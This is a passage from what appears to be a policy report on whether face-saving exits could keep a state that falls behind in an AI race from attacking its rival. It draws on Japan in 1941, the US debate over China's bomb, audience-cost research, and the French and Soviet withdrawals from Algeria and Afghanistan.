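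Japan was also about to lose a naval race. In late 1941 its fleet had 70 percent of the American fleet's tonnage, and Japanese planners correctly forecast that current building programmes would reduce this to 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. They hoped to seize the oil, fortify the western Pacific and make the fighting so bloody that the United States would settle, since they did not expect to conquer it.

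The United States offered to restore trade if Japan left its alliance and withdrew from China and Indochina. Accepting would have ended the oil shortage, so the shortage alone cannot explain why Japan refused. Japan refused partly because it feared for its security. It would still have depended on American oil, and Washington could have threatened to cut off trade again to demand that Japan leave Manchuria and then Korea.

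Japanese leaders also found the terms humiliating. Prime Minister Hideki Tojo warned that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing. Yoshimichi Hara, who spoke for the emperor at the decisive meetings, said that giving in would throw away the gains of earlier wars after the public had endured four years of hardship in China. Admiral Osami Nagano, head of the naval staff, said that surrender would bring "spiritual as well as physical ruin". The oil shortage forced Japan to act soon, and its leaders' fears of dependence and disgrace kept them from accepting the terms, which was the only peaceful way to end the shortage in time.

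Historians disagree about how reasonable Japan's decision to go to war was. Record quotes Samuel Eliot Morison, who called it "a strategic imbecility", and Scott Sagan, who saw a long and agonised debate between two repugnant choices. Roberta Wohlstetter thought that Japan's wish to avoid losing status or giving up national goals had forced it into war, but that its hope of a short war was unrealistic. Ian Kershaw argues that the empire had become both an economic necessity and a matter of honour, which makes the two motives hard to separate even in hindsight.

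Record's evidence suggests that Japan needed both a way to leave China without humiliation and a supply of oil that Washington could not cut off. A slow withdrawal under some neutral description might have been enough if humiliation had mattered most, but Record thinks no Japanese statesman could have accepted an interim deal that left the country reliant on American goodwill.

Pride may also have kept Japan's government from facing the odds. The army regarded a war with the United States as the navy's business and saw no need to worry unless the navy declared outright that it could not win. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned the previous prime minister that he could "run wild" for six months or a year but had no confidence after that. The navy never made a formal declaration, which would have meant admitting that it could not do its main job.

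### The United States and the Chinese bomb

Zelikow notes that American leaders discussed preventive war between 1949, the year of the first Soviet atomic test, and 1954. They did not attack the Soviet Union, but the idea returned in the early 1960s, when China was close to building a nuclear bomb. The United States was then far stronger than China and was trying to keep it from catching up. Burdette and Demelash consider this kind of situation more dangerous in the case of AI.

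William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to reconstruct the American debate over whether to stop China from building nuclear weapons. In January 1963, President John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". By April, American military chiefs had listed options ranging from diplomatic pressure to sabotage, blockade, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. They advised that open force was unrealistic, though it might work with Soviet help. In July, Kennedy's envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was not interested and predicted that having the bomb would make China more restrained. In September, American and Taiwanese officials agreed to study commando raids on Chinese nuclear sites.

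Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was the first civilian official to analyse in detail whether an attack was worthwhile. In October 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not reach the United States. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his view that even long-range Chinese missiles would not remove this "basic asymmetry". He expected China to use its weapons mainly to deter attacks on its own territory.

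In April 1964, a second study, by Robert Johnson, dealt with the attack itself. Johnson thought an attack would delay China by perhaps four or five years, after which the Chinese would probably rebuild underground. He also thought that the United States might not know where all the sites were, that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and that much of the world would condemn an unprovoked attack. A covert raid seemed to him the most politically feasible option, but he preferred to save it until China had openly attacked someone else.

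On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to allow the Chinese test and not take "unprovoked unilateral" military action. They kept open the option of attacking the sites if war broke out for some other reason, and they approached Moscow once more without success. Burr and Richelson give most weight to Johnson's determination to avoid a war with China, which also shaped his policy in Vietnam. He was also weeks from an election and campaigning as the candidate of peace.

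Washington also tried to make the setback look small. In 1962 it approved a propaganda campaign suggesting that China's programme was running late, hoping people would respond to a test by asking what had taken so long. One official wanted to help India test a bomb first, but the secretary of state refused to encourage the spread of nuclear weapons. In late September 1964, the State Department announced that a Chinese test might be near and that China was a long way from being able to deliver a bomb. Most countries reacted calmly when the test came on 16 October. These efforts made the bomb easier to accept, but there is little sign that they decided whether the United States would attack, since Robert Johnson's case against an attack rested on its risks and on the limited military threat from China.

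The test also showed that American intelligence had misjudged China's bomb program. Analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and thought China had a plutonium reactor at Baotou, which seemed the easiest site for a commando team to destroy. The bomb used uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson had said might be impossible to complete. A successful raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

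### Would an AI race favour acceptance?

The United States could accept the Chinese bomb by doing nothing, because China had made no demands and there was no treaty to sign or territory to give up. Japan, by contrast, could avoid war only by publicly abandoning its conquests on a rival's terms. A state that fell behind in AI might be able to accept second place without announcing it, as the United States accepted the Chinese bomb, provided the leading state did not insist on an admission of defeat or large concessions.

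American leaders also had time, because China would need years to build missiles that could reach the United States, and they could watch how it behaved in the meantime. MacDonald and Parent are optimistic about decline partly because they think such windows of vulnerability seldom open as quickly as theorists of preventive war assume. An AI system that sped up AI research might open one in months. Retrenchment would offer little protection at that speed, because new alliances and economic reforms take years to take effect, and a rival with a decisive strategic advantage could prevent a recovery altogether. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the weaker state, that state would have more time and the historical pattern would be a better guide.

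The leading state's own actions can shorten that time, as the oil embargo did. American export controls on AI chips are milder, because China can keep using the chips it has. But chips quickly become outdated for the models people want to run, and a complete cutoff might convince Chinese leaders that waiting would only weaken them.

Force might also look more useful than it does against ordinary economic decline, because an AI leader's data centres and chip factories are possible targets, whereas a rival's better schools and faster productivity growth are not. The gain might be temporary, as Robert Johnson expected in China's case, because the leader would keep its researchers and much of its knowledge. A short delay could still appeal to a government that believed it was a few months from catching up.

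Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to expect a state that falls behind in AI to accept its position. Japan's leaders hoped to fight a limited war, and China could not strike American cities in 1964, but an open attack by the United States or China on the other would be far riskier now. The losing state might still be tempted by sabotage, which American officials continued to study in 1963 after their military chiefs had advised against open force.

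### The crises that historians miss

The American debate over whether to attack China's nuclear programme stayed largely hidden for a generation. In 1988 Bundy described it as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". An interview in which another official described Kennedy's interest in an attack remained secret until 1994. When a senior CIA official raised the subject in September 1964, White House staff told him to keep his mouth shut. Robert Johnson's full study of an attack was still secret when Burr and Richelson wrote. They also could not tell whether the Soviet Union was serious when it threatened China's nuclear programme in August 1969, during border fighting between the two countries.

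Abandoned plans to attack are easier to hide than wars, and governments have good reason to hide them, so historians probably undercount them. The missing cases could strengthen or weaken the argument for face-saving exits. If private concessions persuaded many of these governments not to attack, exits work more often than the known history suggests. But if leaders gave up because an attack looked too dangerous or unlikely to succeed, as President Johnson mostly did, exits deserve little of the credit.

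## What face is and what it costs a government to lose it

A government loses face when events publicly contradict something it has claimed about itself. The idea comes from the study of everyday encounters, where Goffman (1967), in *Interaction Ritual*, defined face as the positive social value a person claims through the position others think he has taken. People lose face when something comes out that does not fit that position, so the loss depends on what they claimed. Someone who never claimed to sing well loses little face by singing badly at a party. Similarly, Brazil trails the United States in AI by more than China does, but it loses little face over the gap because no Brazilian government has staked its standing on leading the field.

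Goffman distinguished saving face from giving face. A person saves face by keeping up the impression that he has not lost it, and someone else gives him face by arranging a better position for him than he could have taken alone. People often help others save face by going along with claims they privately doubt, partly because most people dislike watching a humiliation. A leading state may not mind seeing its rival humiliated, but it could have practical reasons to go along with the rival's claims.

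Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, took a narrower view. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he gave little weight to face as pride but thought a country's reputation for action was worth fighting over, because if a country backs down in one place, others may doubt its promises and threats elsewhere. O'Neill, in *Honor, Symbols, and War*, used game theory to study face, insults and apologies. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), in *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, draw on O'Neill for a third definition of face, as beliefs about how far others will defer to someone. On this definition, a government loses face when people start to expect others to stop giving way to it.

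This report combines these definitions and treats face as the standing a government claims before its own public, its elite and other states, which a visible retreat can damage. Face depends on what people believe and on what they think others believe. Suppose every minister in a government privately knows that the rival's AI is far ahead, but each thinks the others don't know. The leader can carry on as before. If the rival then gives a public demonstration, the ministers learn nothing new about the technology, but each now knows that the others know, and the leader has to explain himself.

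Most of the evidence below comes from American voters, British prime ministers and European empires, although Western writers often treat face as an Asian concern. Nair (2019), in *Saving face in diplomacy*, criticises scholars for either using the word as a loose synonym for status and reputation or treating face as a cultural trait of people outside Europe and America.

### Four losses that are easy to confuse

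When an official says his country cannot retreat because it would lose face, he may be worried about his leader's job or about the country's rank, honour or reputation for resolve. An exit can protect one of these without protecting the others.

A leader's job depends on the people who can remove him, and they are not always the voters. In January 1961, about three-quarters of French voters backed President Charles de Gaulle's plan to let Algeria decide its own future. In April, a group of generals seized Algiers to stop him. The coup collapsed within days, but it showed that part of the army could refuse to tolerate an exit that most voters accepted. A Chinese leader who accepted second place in AI would have to satisfy the party elite and the armed forces, perhaps before anyone else.

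A setback that nobody else sees can harm a state's security without harming its face. Dafoe and colleagues, again following O'Neill, note that a humiliation usually does much less damage when the people who saw it don't know whether others did. American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956. Soviet radar tracked them, but for almost four years Soviet defences could not bring one down, and Moscow protested only in private. On 1 May 1960 a missile hit one, and the flights became public. About two weeks later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, abandoned a summit in Paris after President Dwight Eisenhower refused to apologise. Khrushchev may have had other reasons to leave, but the flights had exposed his country's defences just as badly before they became public. Similarly, a government that alone knew how far it had fallen behind in AI would not yet have lost face, but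 it could still be afraid enough to attack.

Status and reputation for resolve can also change independently. Dafoe and colleagues define status as a position relative to others that those others recognise, which shapes who is expected to give way to whom. A state has a reputation for resolve if others expect it to stand firm in a particular sort of dispute. Britain damaged its reputation for resolve in 1956, when it abandoned its invasion of Egypt under American pressure, but it kept its formal status as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council.

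Leaders often conflate the two. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned that if Russia failed to protect Serbia it would have to take "second place among the Powers". *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Jonathan Renshon's book *Fighting for Status*, shows how differently scholars can interpret this. Renshon thinks Russian leaders saw the crisis mostly as a matter of status and had very little of material value at stake. Jack Levy, who introduces the discussion, thinks they feared for Russia's reputation for resolve, its influence in the Balkans and the balance of power. He points out that Sazonov said little about status or honour in his report to the tsar the next day. Some other mark of rank might have satisfied Russia if Renshon is right, whereas if Levy is right it needed reassurance about Austria and Germany.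 Intelligence analysts interpreting a Chinese or American leader's speech about AI would have the same problem, and they would not have archives to consult.

Honour is even harder to bargain over. It generally includes a willingness to retaliate and to keep commitments, and a concern for being seen as honourable. In a negotiation over interests alone, someone who offers a concession and gets no agreement has lost nothing. O'Neill (2003), in *Mediating National Honour*, draws on the era of duelling to explain that with honour, merely making the offer reveals a willingness to compromise over it. Each side may therefore wait for the other to make an offer, and a mediator can help by proposing terms that neither would dare to suggest.

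An article from the Cato Institute cites Lanoszka and Hunzeker, who argue that honour kept Britain, France and Russia fighting in the First World War when they could have negotiated. On this account, the allies believed by December 1916 that only destroying the German regime could remove the dishonour they had suffered. The allies also had good reasons to fear a Germany that kept its army and its conquests, so here too the motives are hard to separate.

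Leaders differ in how much they care about losing face. In *Honor and War*, Dafoe and Caughey (2016) compared the third of American presidents raised in the South, a region known for its culture of honour, with the rest. Disputes under Southern presidents were twice as likely to involve the use of force, lasted twice as long on average and were three times as likely to end in an American victory. The comparison rests on a small number of presidents, who may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that an exit acceptable to one president could insult another.

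### What voters punish

Political scientists have studied the threat to a leader's job more closely than the other three losses. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which either of two leaders can attack, give way or raise the stakes at any point. A leader who gives way loses support for abandoning a public position. This loss, called an audience cost, grows the longer the two confront each other in public. A bluffing leader would not want to build up such a cost, so a leader who does shows that he is serious. But the cost also makes it harder for him to back down. If both leaders commit themselves before either learns how determined the other is, they can end up fighting over something that neither thought worth a war at the start.

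In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) tested whether voters disapprove more of a leader who makes a threat and doesn't carry it out. More than a thousand American adults read a story in which one country invaded another. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out. In another, he threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, so the main difference was the broken threat. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher among those who read about the broken threat. Tomz found these audience costs in a wide range of conditions, and they were larger when the president escalated further before retreating.

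A leader choosing between retreat and attack also needs to know how a war would affect his popularity. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck measured a president's approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including winning a war and losing one. They found that a president's own words affect how much approval he loses by backing down.

The standard experiment can combine two penalties, because voters might dislike both a president's threat of force and his failure to carry it out. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call the first penalty a belligerence cost and the second an inconsistency cost. Separating them requires a third group that reads about a president who carries out his threat. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent approve when the president stays out, 52 percent when he threatens and fights, and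 44 percent when he threatens and retreats. The usual comparison of 60 with 44 gives an audience cost of 16 points, but half of that is a penalty for making the threat at all, which the president would incur even if he kept his word.

Kertzer and Brutger found that the usual experiments can overstate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the punishment a leader faces depends on who their supporters are. Doves, who were never keen on the confrontation, mostly punish the leader for making the threat, while hawks mostly punish the retreat. A leader with dovish supporters therefore has an easier exit. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) questions whether voters who punish an empty threat are defending the nation's reputation, and considers whether they simply think the leader incompetent.

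If voters are judging competence, a good explanation for backing down should help, and it does. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012), in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, gave Americans a similar story, but in some versions the president explained that new information had made retreat sensible. In an earlier draft, they reported that audience costs "shrink dramatically" when the president can shape how the public sees the crisis. A president who fell behind in AI could use this kind of explanation if, for example, a new intelligence assessment found the rival's system less dangerous than feared, but would find it much harder if the new information was that the rival had won.

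In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese respondents about a crisis with Japan over disputed islands and varied the government's reason for de-escalating. Approval of the government was higher when it appealed to China's peaceful identity, accepted United Nations mediation, cited the economic cost of war or promised economic sanctions in place of force. Retreating because of an American military threat did not help. The leading state's behaviour therefore affects the losing government's standing at home. If Washington boasts that its pressure forced Beijing to stop, it undermines the explanations that would have made stopping acceptable to the Chinese public.

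Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two survey experiments in China for *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). Respondents disapproved when the government failed to carry out an explicit threat, but they approved of bluster, meaning tough language too vague to commit the government to anything. They also responded well when officials justified restraint by promising success later. A Chinese leader could apparently sound angry about an AI setback, do very little and gain support. But surveys in an authoritarian state may miss what people are afraid to say, and they can't measure how generals or senior party officials would react.

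Public opinion is less useful for holding a government to a promise of peace. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated an earlier American experiment in which leaders lost public support if they threatened to fight and then stayed out, and also if they promised to stay out and then fought. The repeat, run in the summer of 2021, again found a penalty for abandoning a threat, but none for breaking a promise to stay out. If this holds more widely, a government that promised not to attack a rival's AI programme would lose little support for breaking its word, and the rival would be unwise to count on voters to enforce the promise.

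### What happens in real crises

Historians and political scientists who looked for audience costs outside surveys had trouble finding them. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) reviewed crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states, focusing on those the theory should explain well. They found hardly any in which audience costs played a significant part, and none in which a dovish public punished a leader merely for failing to carry out a threat. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises in *Audience Costs* (2012) and reached a similar conclusion.

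Snyder and Borghard think that leaders mostly avoid getting trapped by their own threats. Leaders prefer warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" to ultimatums. The Eisenhower administration, for example, promised to answer aggression at places and by means of its own choosing. When leaders want to retreat, they can argue that the rival did something slightly different from what they had warned against, or that they have already responded in some less drastic way. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua when it learned that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there after all. All of this is easier when the opponent cooperates.

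They also found that publics care more about results than about consistency. When Britain confronted France at Fashoda, on the Nile, in 1898, the British public was furious about the French advance and hardliners in the cabinet were demanding action. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, was more flexible than either the public or the hardliners. His government then published its uncompromising diplomatic letters, which made retreat harder, but the pressure came from what people already wanted and would have existed even if he had kept quiet.

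Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid situations that would trigger it, so the historical record contains few examples. Snyder and Borghard accept part of this but note that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, which lets researchers observe the consequences. In their reading, the public did not punish Britain's leader for backing down at Suez, but did punish the American president in the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979–81. They also suspect that surveys exaggerate the effect by drawing attention to a broken threat that a busy newspaper reader might overlook.

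The two bodies of evidence can be reconciled, because Tomz measured what happens to a leader who has no excuse, while real leaders usually prepare one. This is fairly encouraging for face-saving exits, since it suggests that governments find them often and without much help. It also means that an outside mediator's formula may add less than the mediator expects.

A government can lose face over AI without ever having promised to win, so careful wording cannot entirely prevent it. Schelling observed that a government publicly challenged to a game of chicken can't decline to play, because declining counts as losing. Snyder and Borghard likewise found plenty of concern for national honour even when leaders had made no threat.

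Exits also have a drawback, because audience costs do some good. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimated these costs for each country from a model of repeated disputes. A country with higher audience costs starts more disputes, because its opponents expect it to stand firm and tend to give way. But the model also implies that higher audience costs everywhere would bring more peace. If every government knew that its rivals could always retreat gracefully, each might take threats less seriously and test them more often, so the safest exit may be one that nobody expected when the crisis began.

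Making a threat public may not add much to its force. In *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023), Americans judged how determined a country was in an invented crisis, and public threats seemed only slightly more convincing than private ones. A government worried about a rival's AI could warn the rival privately, losing a little credibility but keeping far more freedom to change its mind.

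### Lost status and later aggression

A government that accepts a humiliation may later start a conflict with another state. Renshon defines a status concern as the shortfall between the status a state receives and the status it thinks it deserves. Using experiments, historical cases and statistics on disputes, he found that the larger this shortfall, the more likely a state is to start military disputes and wars. States tend to compare themselves with a local group of peers, so a shortfall within that group predicts conflict better than one in the world as a whole. States with a shortfall also tend to pick weaker opponents, because starting and winning a fight raises a state's status.

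In a separate experiment with senior military and political leaders, Renshon found that fear of losing status made people more likely to keep spending money on a failing investment. A sense of power protected some of them from this effect. The AI equivalent would be a government that kept funding its effort in a race it could no longer win.

Renshon describes status-seeking as mostly a calculated strategy. Joslyn Barnhart, another contributor to the discussion of his book, gives more weight to anger. According to Levy and colleagues, she argues that states are especially likely to compete for status after being publicly humiliated or disrespected. She has used this idea to study the European scramble for African colonies and the aggression of humiliated states against countries that had no part in the original insult. Levy thinks Japan attacked China in 1894 partly for strategic reasons and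 partly to win recognition from the Europeans as a great power.

Robert Trager suggests that the statistical finding could partly follow from the definitions. A state counts as dissatisfied when it has more power than its status reflects, and such a state is also in a better position to attack. Power might then explain some of the attacks that seem to come from dissatisfaction over status.

Levy also points to Germany, which built a battle fleet before the First World War largely to gain recognition as a world power. By 1911–12 it could not seriously challenge Britain at sea, so it abandoned the naval race without any agreement and moved money back to the army. Relations with Britain improved for a time. The naval race resembles AI competition in being expensive and technological, but the comparison is limited because Germany had a strong army to fall back on and was at war with Britain by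 August 1914. Germany did not respond to the naval setback with a preventive attack on the British fleet, but it was not content after accepting the setback either.

This research adds a reason to offer exits to states that fall behind in AI. A losing state that avoids attacking its rival could still look for an easier victory over a smaller neighbour. Helping it accept second place with some dignity might prevent that conflict, even if an attack on the rival was never likely.

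### Adding a face cost to the model

In the earlier example of two states dividing a benefit, fighting now was worth 4 to the losing state. Accepting was worth 4.15 if its chance of winning declined gradually, from 0.5 to 0.45, but only 1 if that chance collapsed to 0.1. Now suppose accepting also carries a face cost, meaning everything the government loses because others see it retreat.

| Value of accepting before face | Face cost | Value of accepting after face | Value of fighting | Result |
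|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.15 | 0 | 4.15 | 4 | Peace |
| 4.15 | 0.3 | 3.85 | 4 | War |
| 4.15 | 0.1 | 4.05 | 4 | Peace |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4 | War |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | War |

In the gradual decline, a face cost of 0.3 turns peace into war, and an exit that cuts it to 0.1 restores peace. In the collapse, the government attacks even if the exit removes the face cost completely. More generally, if accepting is worth *A* before face, an exit that lowers the face cost from *f* to *g* prevents war only when

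4 + *g* < *A* < 4 + *f*.

That range can be very narrow. A face cost of 0.3 changes the decision only if the chance of winning will fall to between about 0.43 and 0.47 next period. If the chance will stay above 0.47, the government accepts despite the humiliation. If it will fall below 0.43, the government fights whatever the face cost, even if it is zero.

The choice can also be close when the decline is steep, if war is harmful enough. Suppose the losing state's chance of winning will fall to 0.1, but war would lower its payoff by 4.2 instead of 1. Fighting is then worth 0.8 and accepting is worth 1. If accepting also brings a loss of face worth 0.3, the government again chooses war, and reducing that loss to 0.1 again prevents it. If war would lower the payoff by 8, fighting is worth −3, and the loss of face would have to exceed 4 to change the decision. Open war between the United States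 and China probably belongs in this last category, where fear of the war almost entirely determines the decision. Sabotage would do the state less harm than war, so the decision is more likely to be close enough for face to settle it.

Losing a war is humiliating too. In the second row of the table, suppose that defeat would carry a face cost of 0.4. With an even chance of defeat, this lowers the value of fighting by 0.2 to 3.8, just below the 3.85 for accepting, so the government now stays at peace without any exit. Trager and Vavreck's comparison matters because a leader who fears humiliation has grounds to avoid a war he might lose. But victory could bring glory, and an optimistic leader will think more about that.

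Fearon's point about time also fits the model. Suppose a public confrontation adds 0.05 to the face cost every week. In the gradual decline, accepting starts 0.15 ahead of fighting, so the advantage is gone after three weeks. An exit that would have worked in the first week might need to be much more generous in the sixth.

This doesn't show how common close cases are, because the numbers are invented and no one can measure a real government's loss of face on the same scale as its security. Governments that spend months arguing over whether to attack may be closer to indifference than average, so exits would matter more in serious crises than the narrow range suggests. The American debate over China's nuclear programme suggests otherwise, because although it lasted more than a year, the arguments that prevailed were mostly about danger and military value.

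### When leaders call the race decisive

For years, leaders have made public statements about AI that increase the face they would lose by falling behind. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. That year the Chinese government set a goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In Goffman's terms, each has claimed a position that events could contradict.

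These claims are vague enough for leaders to retreat from them easily. Nobody has said exactly what winning the race means, and the usual measures of the AI gap differ by months. A president could point to the number of American data centres, and a Chinese leader to the number of factories that use AI. China's goal has a date attached, but "main centre of AI innovation" can mean many things. Evidence from Snyder and Borghard, and from Weiss and Dafoe, suggests that abandoning boasts like these would do a government fairly little political damage. Backing down from an explicit threat to stop a rival from building superintelligence would do more, especially if the government had repeated the threat during a crisis.

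Calling the race decisive does more harm than boasting about it, because it also changes what people believe about security. A government that has spent years telling its officials that second place means subjugation will have trouble persuading them that second place is tolerable. In the model, such talk raises the face cost and also lowers the value the government puts on accepting. If that value drops from 4.15 towards 1, even a perfect exit fails. The rival also hears the speeches and may conclude that the speaker intends to use a decisive advantage if he gets one.

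A justification that satisfies the public at home can also alarm the rival state. Weiss and Dafoe found that Chinese respondents accepted restraint more readily when their government promised future success, and an American president would probably be tempted to make the same promise. But a losing state that promises its public a later win also signals to the leading state that the race has not ended. The leading state would then have less reason to relax and, if it feared losing its advantage, more reason to strike first.

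## Shifting the blame for a setback

A government can also protect its standing by persuading the public that somebody else caused the setback. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argues that politicians try harder to avoid blame for unpopular actions than to win credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. To avoid blame, a president losing an AI race could keep the issue off the agenda by stopping officials from publishing comparisons with the rival, scapegoat a company for lax security, pass the next decision to a commission, or join the popular side at the last moment by announcing that he had never believed in racing.

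Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish between blame avoidance that officeholders plan in advance and blame avoidance that begins after they are accused. When a state is falling behind slowly, planning ahead probably works better than reacting, because a report that questions the value of winning the AI race looks like an excuse if it first appears after the state has lost.

### Why successors can stop more easily

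Most of the evidence on who gets the blame comes from wars. In *The Decider's Dilemma*, Croco (2011) calls a leader culpable if he was in charge when the war began, or if he took over during it and had political ties to a culpable predecessor. She found that domestic audiences punish culpable leaders who lose, but not other leaders who lose. Her dataset covers 85 wars and 396 leaders (Croco, *Understanding Leader Behavior*).

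Culpable leaders also got better results, apparently because they held out for them. In any given month, culpable leaders had about twice the odds of fighting on instead of settling for a loss or a draw. Among leaders who took over midwar, culpable ones had about 2.5 to 6.5 times the odds, depending on what else Croco controlled for, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Cochran (2022), in *Will Putin's War in Ukraine Continue Without Him?*, doubts that successors are so free to end a war. He studied 85 leaders in long and costly foreign interventions. Of those who had started the war, 86 percent kept fighting until they left office or could plausibly say they had won, as did 66 percent of those who inherited one. Cochran stresses how alike the two groups are, but inheritors were more than twice as likely to stop short of victory (34 percent against 14 percent), though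 most still did not.

Cochran explains the stubbornness of successors by listing four accusations that a leader may face after a failed war:

- The "pretender" started a foolish war.
- The "bungler" fought it badly.
- The "backstabber" gave up when victory was still possible.
- The "sellout" accepted a worse peace than he could have had.

Only the first is limited to the leader who began the war. A successor who wants to end the war is especially exposed to the third and fourth, and Cochran thinks the successor needs the army's support to survive them. Generals will support him only if they trust him not to scapegoat them.

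A leader may be able to blame a scapegoat and stay in office. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found that wars ending in defeat were shorter when the losing government replaced its foreign minister. They suggest that a new minister lets the leader concede without taking full responsibility. They measured how long the wars lasted but did not test whether the leader escaped punishment.

### Leaders who cannot afford to lose

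Some leaders fight on because they expect to lose much more than an election. *Fighting for Survival* (Goemans, 2000) distinguishes leaders who keep power after a defeat, those who lose it, and those who lose it and also suffer exile, prison or death. *War and Punishment* (Goemans, 2000) argues that democracies and full dictatorships both tend to leave a losing war early, democracies to appease voters and dictatorships to stay strong enough to hold off enemies at home. The most stubborn governments are mixed regimes, in which several groups compete for power but much of the population is excluded. Their leaders expect severe punishment even for a modest defeat.

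Suppose a leader values losing office at −3 and going to prison at −10. If he fights on, he has a one-in-ten chance of victory, worth 0, and otherwise suffers a disaster that puts him in prison, so fighting on is worth −9. He will settle if he would lose only his office, but if he would go to prison even after settling, he will keep fighting, although he knows he will probably lose. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Prorok similarly expects culpable leaders in civil wars to gamble this way.

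In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) found that about 8 percent of leaders who lost office by regular means, such as an election, suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80 percent of those removed by coups or other irregular means. International conflict barely changed a leader's risk of regular removal but significantly affected the risk of irregular removal. Goemans argues that German and Russian leaders stayed in the First World War after realising they were losing because they feared what would follow if they lost power.

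An exit for a leader in that position would have to make him personally safe, which a dignified communiqué would not do. Krcmaric found evidence of this in what followed the 1998 arrest in London of Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator. Once leaders saw that exile might lead to a trial, those responsible for atrocities became less likely to flee, and civil conflicts lasted longer.

### De Gaulle and Algeria

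France had been fighting Algerian nationalists since November 1954, and six prime ministers had failed to win or end the war. In May 1958, settlers and army officers in Algiers rebelled because they feared the next government would negotiate. They called for General Charles de Gaulle, who had led the Free French in the Second World War and had been out of office since 1946, to take power. Parliament made him prime minister on 1 June and allowed him to draft a new constitution, which about four-fifths of voters in mainland France approved in September.

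The new constitution let de Gaulle blame the failure in Algeria on a republic that no longer existed. He had long argued that the old system produced weak governments at the mercy of quarrelling parties. He had also played no part in the governments that began the war, which makes him nearly a pure case of Croco's non-culpable successor.

De Gaulle was open to the charge of betrayal, since many of the people who had brought him to power expected him to keep Algeria French. He moved towards independence in stages. In September 1959 he first promised Algerians a choice about their future, and French voters backed the plan sixteen months later. In April 1961 he told journalists that decolonisation was in France's interest and was therefore its policy. During the generals' coup later that month, he appeared on television in uniform and forbade soldiers to obey its leaders. Conscripts heard him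 on their transistor radios, and many refused to follow the rebels.

France signed the Évian Accords with the nationalists in March 1962, and about nine in ten voters approved them in April. By then the blame had shifted to the mutinous officers and to the OAS, an underground army of settlers and soldiers whose bombings and murders discredited their cause. The OAS nearly killed de Gaulle in an ambush that August.

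The exit was slow and harmed many people. Slightly more than half of the war took place after de Gaulle came to power. About 25,000 French soldiers died over the whole war, and most estimates put Algerian deaths at several hundred thousand. Most of the roughly one million European settlers left within months of the accords, which had promised to protect them. France abandoned most of the Algerians who had fought on its side, and the victors killed many thousands of them.

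Parts of the settlement did not last long. France gave up its naval base at Mers-el-Kébir in 1968, nine years before the lease ran out, and Algeria took control of French oil interests in 1971. But no French government tried to reverse independence, de Gaulle stayed in office until 1969, and his constitution is still in force.

### Gorbachev and Afghanistan

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979 to rescue a communist government that was losing control of the country. According to Halliday (1999), in *Soviet foreign policymaking and the Afghanistan war*, five men probably made the decision at an informal meeting in the office of the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Brezhnev's first two successors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, continued the war. By the time Mikhail Gorbachev took over in March 1985, four of those five men were dead.

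Gorbachev had not made the decision, but he came from the same party leadership, so he probably counts as culpable under Croco's definition. He wanted to leave Afghanistan almost from the start. *Afghanistan and the Soviet Withdrawal 1989* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2009) uses Soviet documents to show that in his first week in office he told the Afghan leader, Babrak Karmal, that the troops could not stay forever. At a Politburo meeting on 17 October 1985, he read from citizens' letters complaining about the war, and the leadership agreed in principle to withdraw. A record published by the National Security Archive shows that the next month he offered President Ronald Reagan a package combining withdrawal with a non-aligned Afghanistan and guarantees against outside interference.

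The last Soviet soldier left Afghanistan more than three years after the decision in principle to withdraw, and more than 3,000 Soviet soldiers died in that time. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, Gorbachev later explained that Soviet leaders feared the world would see a humiliating retreat, and that they kept trying to leave behind a stable and friendly government. Halliday adds that the leadership was divided, that Afghan communists stalled, and that some American officials wanted Soviet forces to stay and keep taking losses. Even Gorbachev seems to have given the army one more chance to win in 1985–86.

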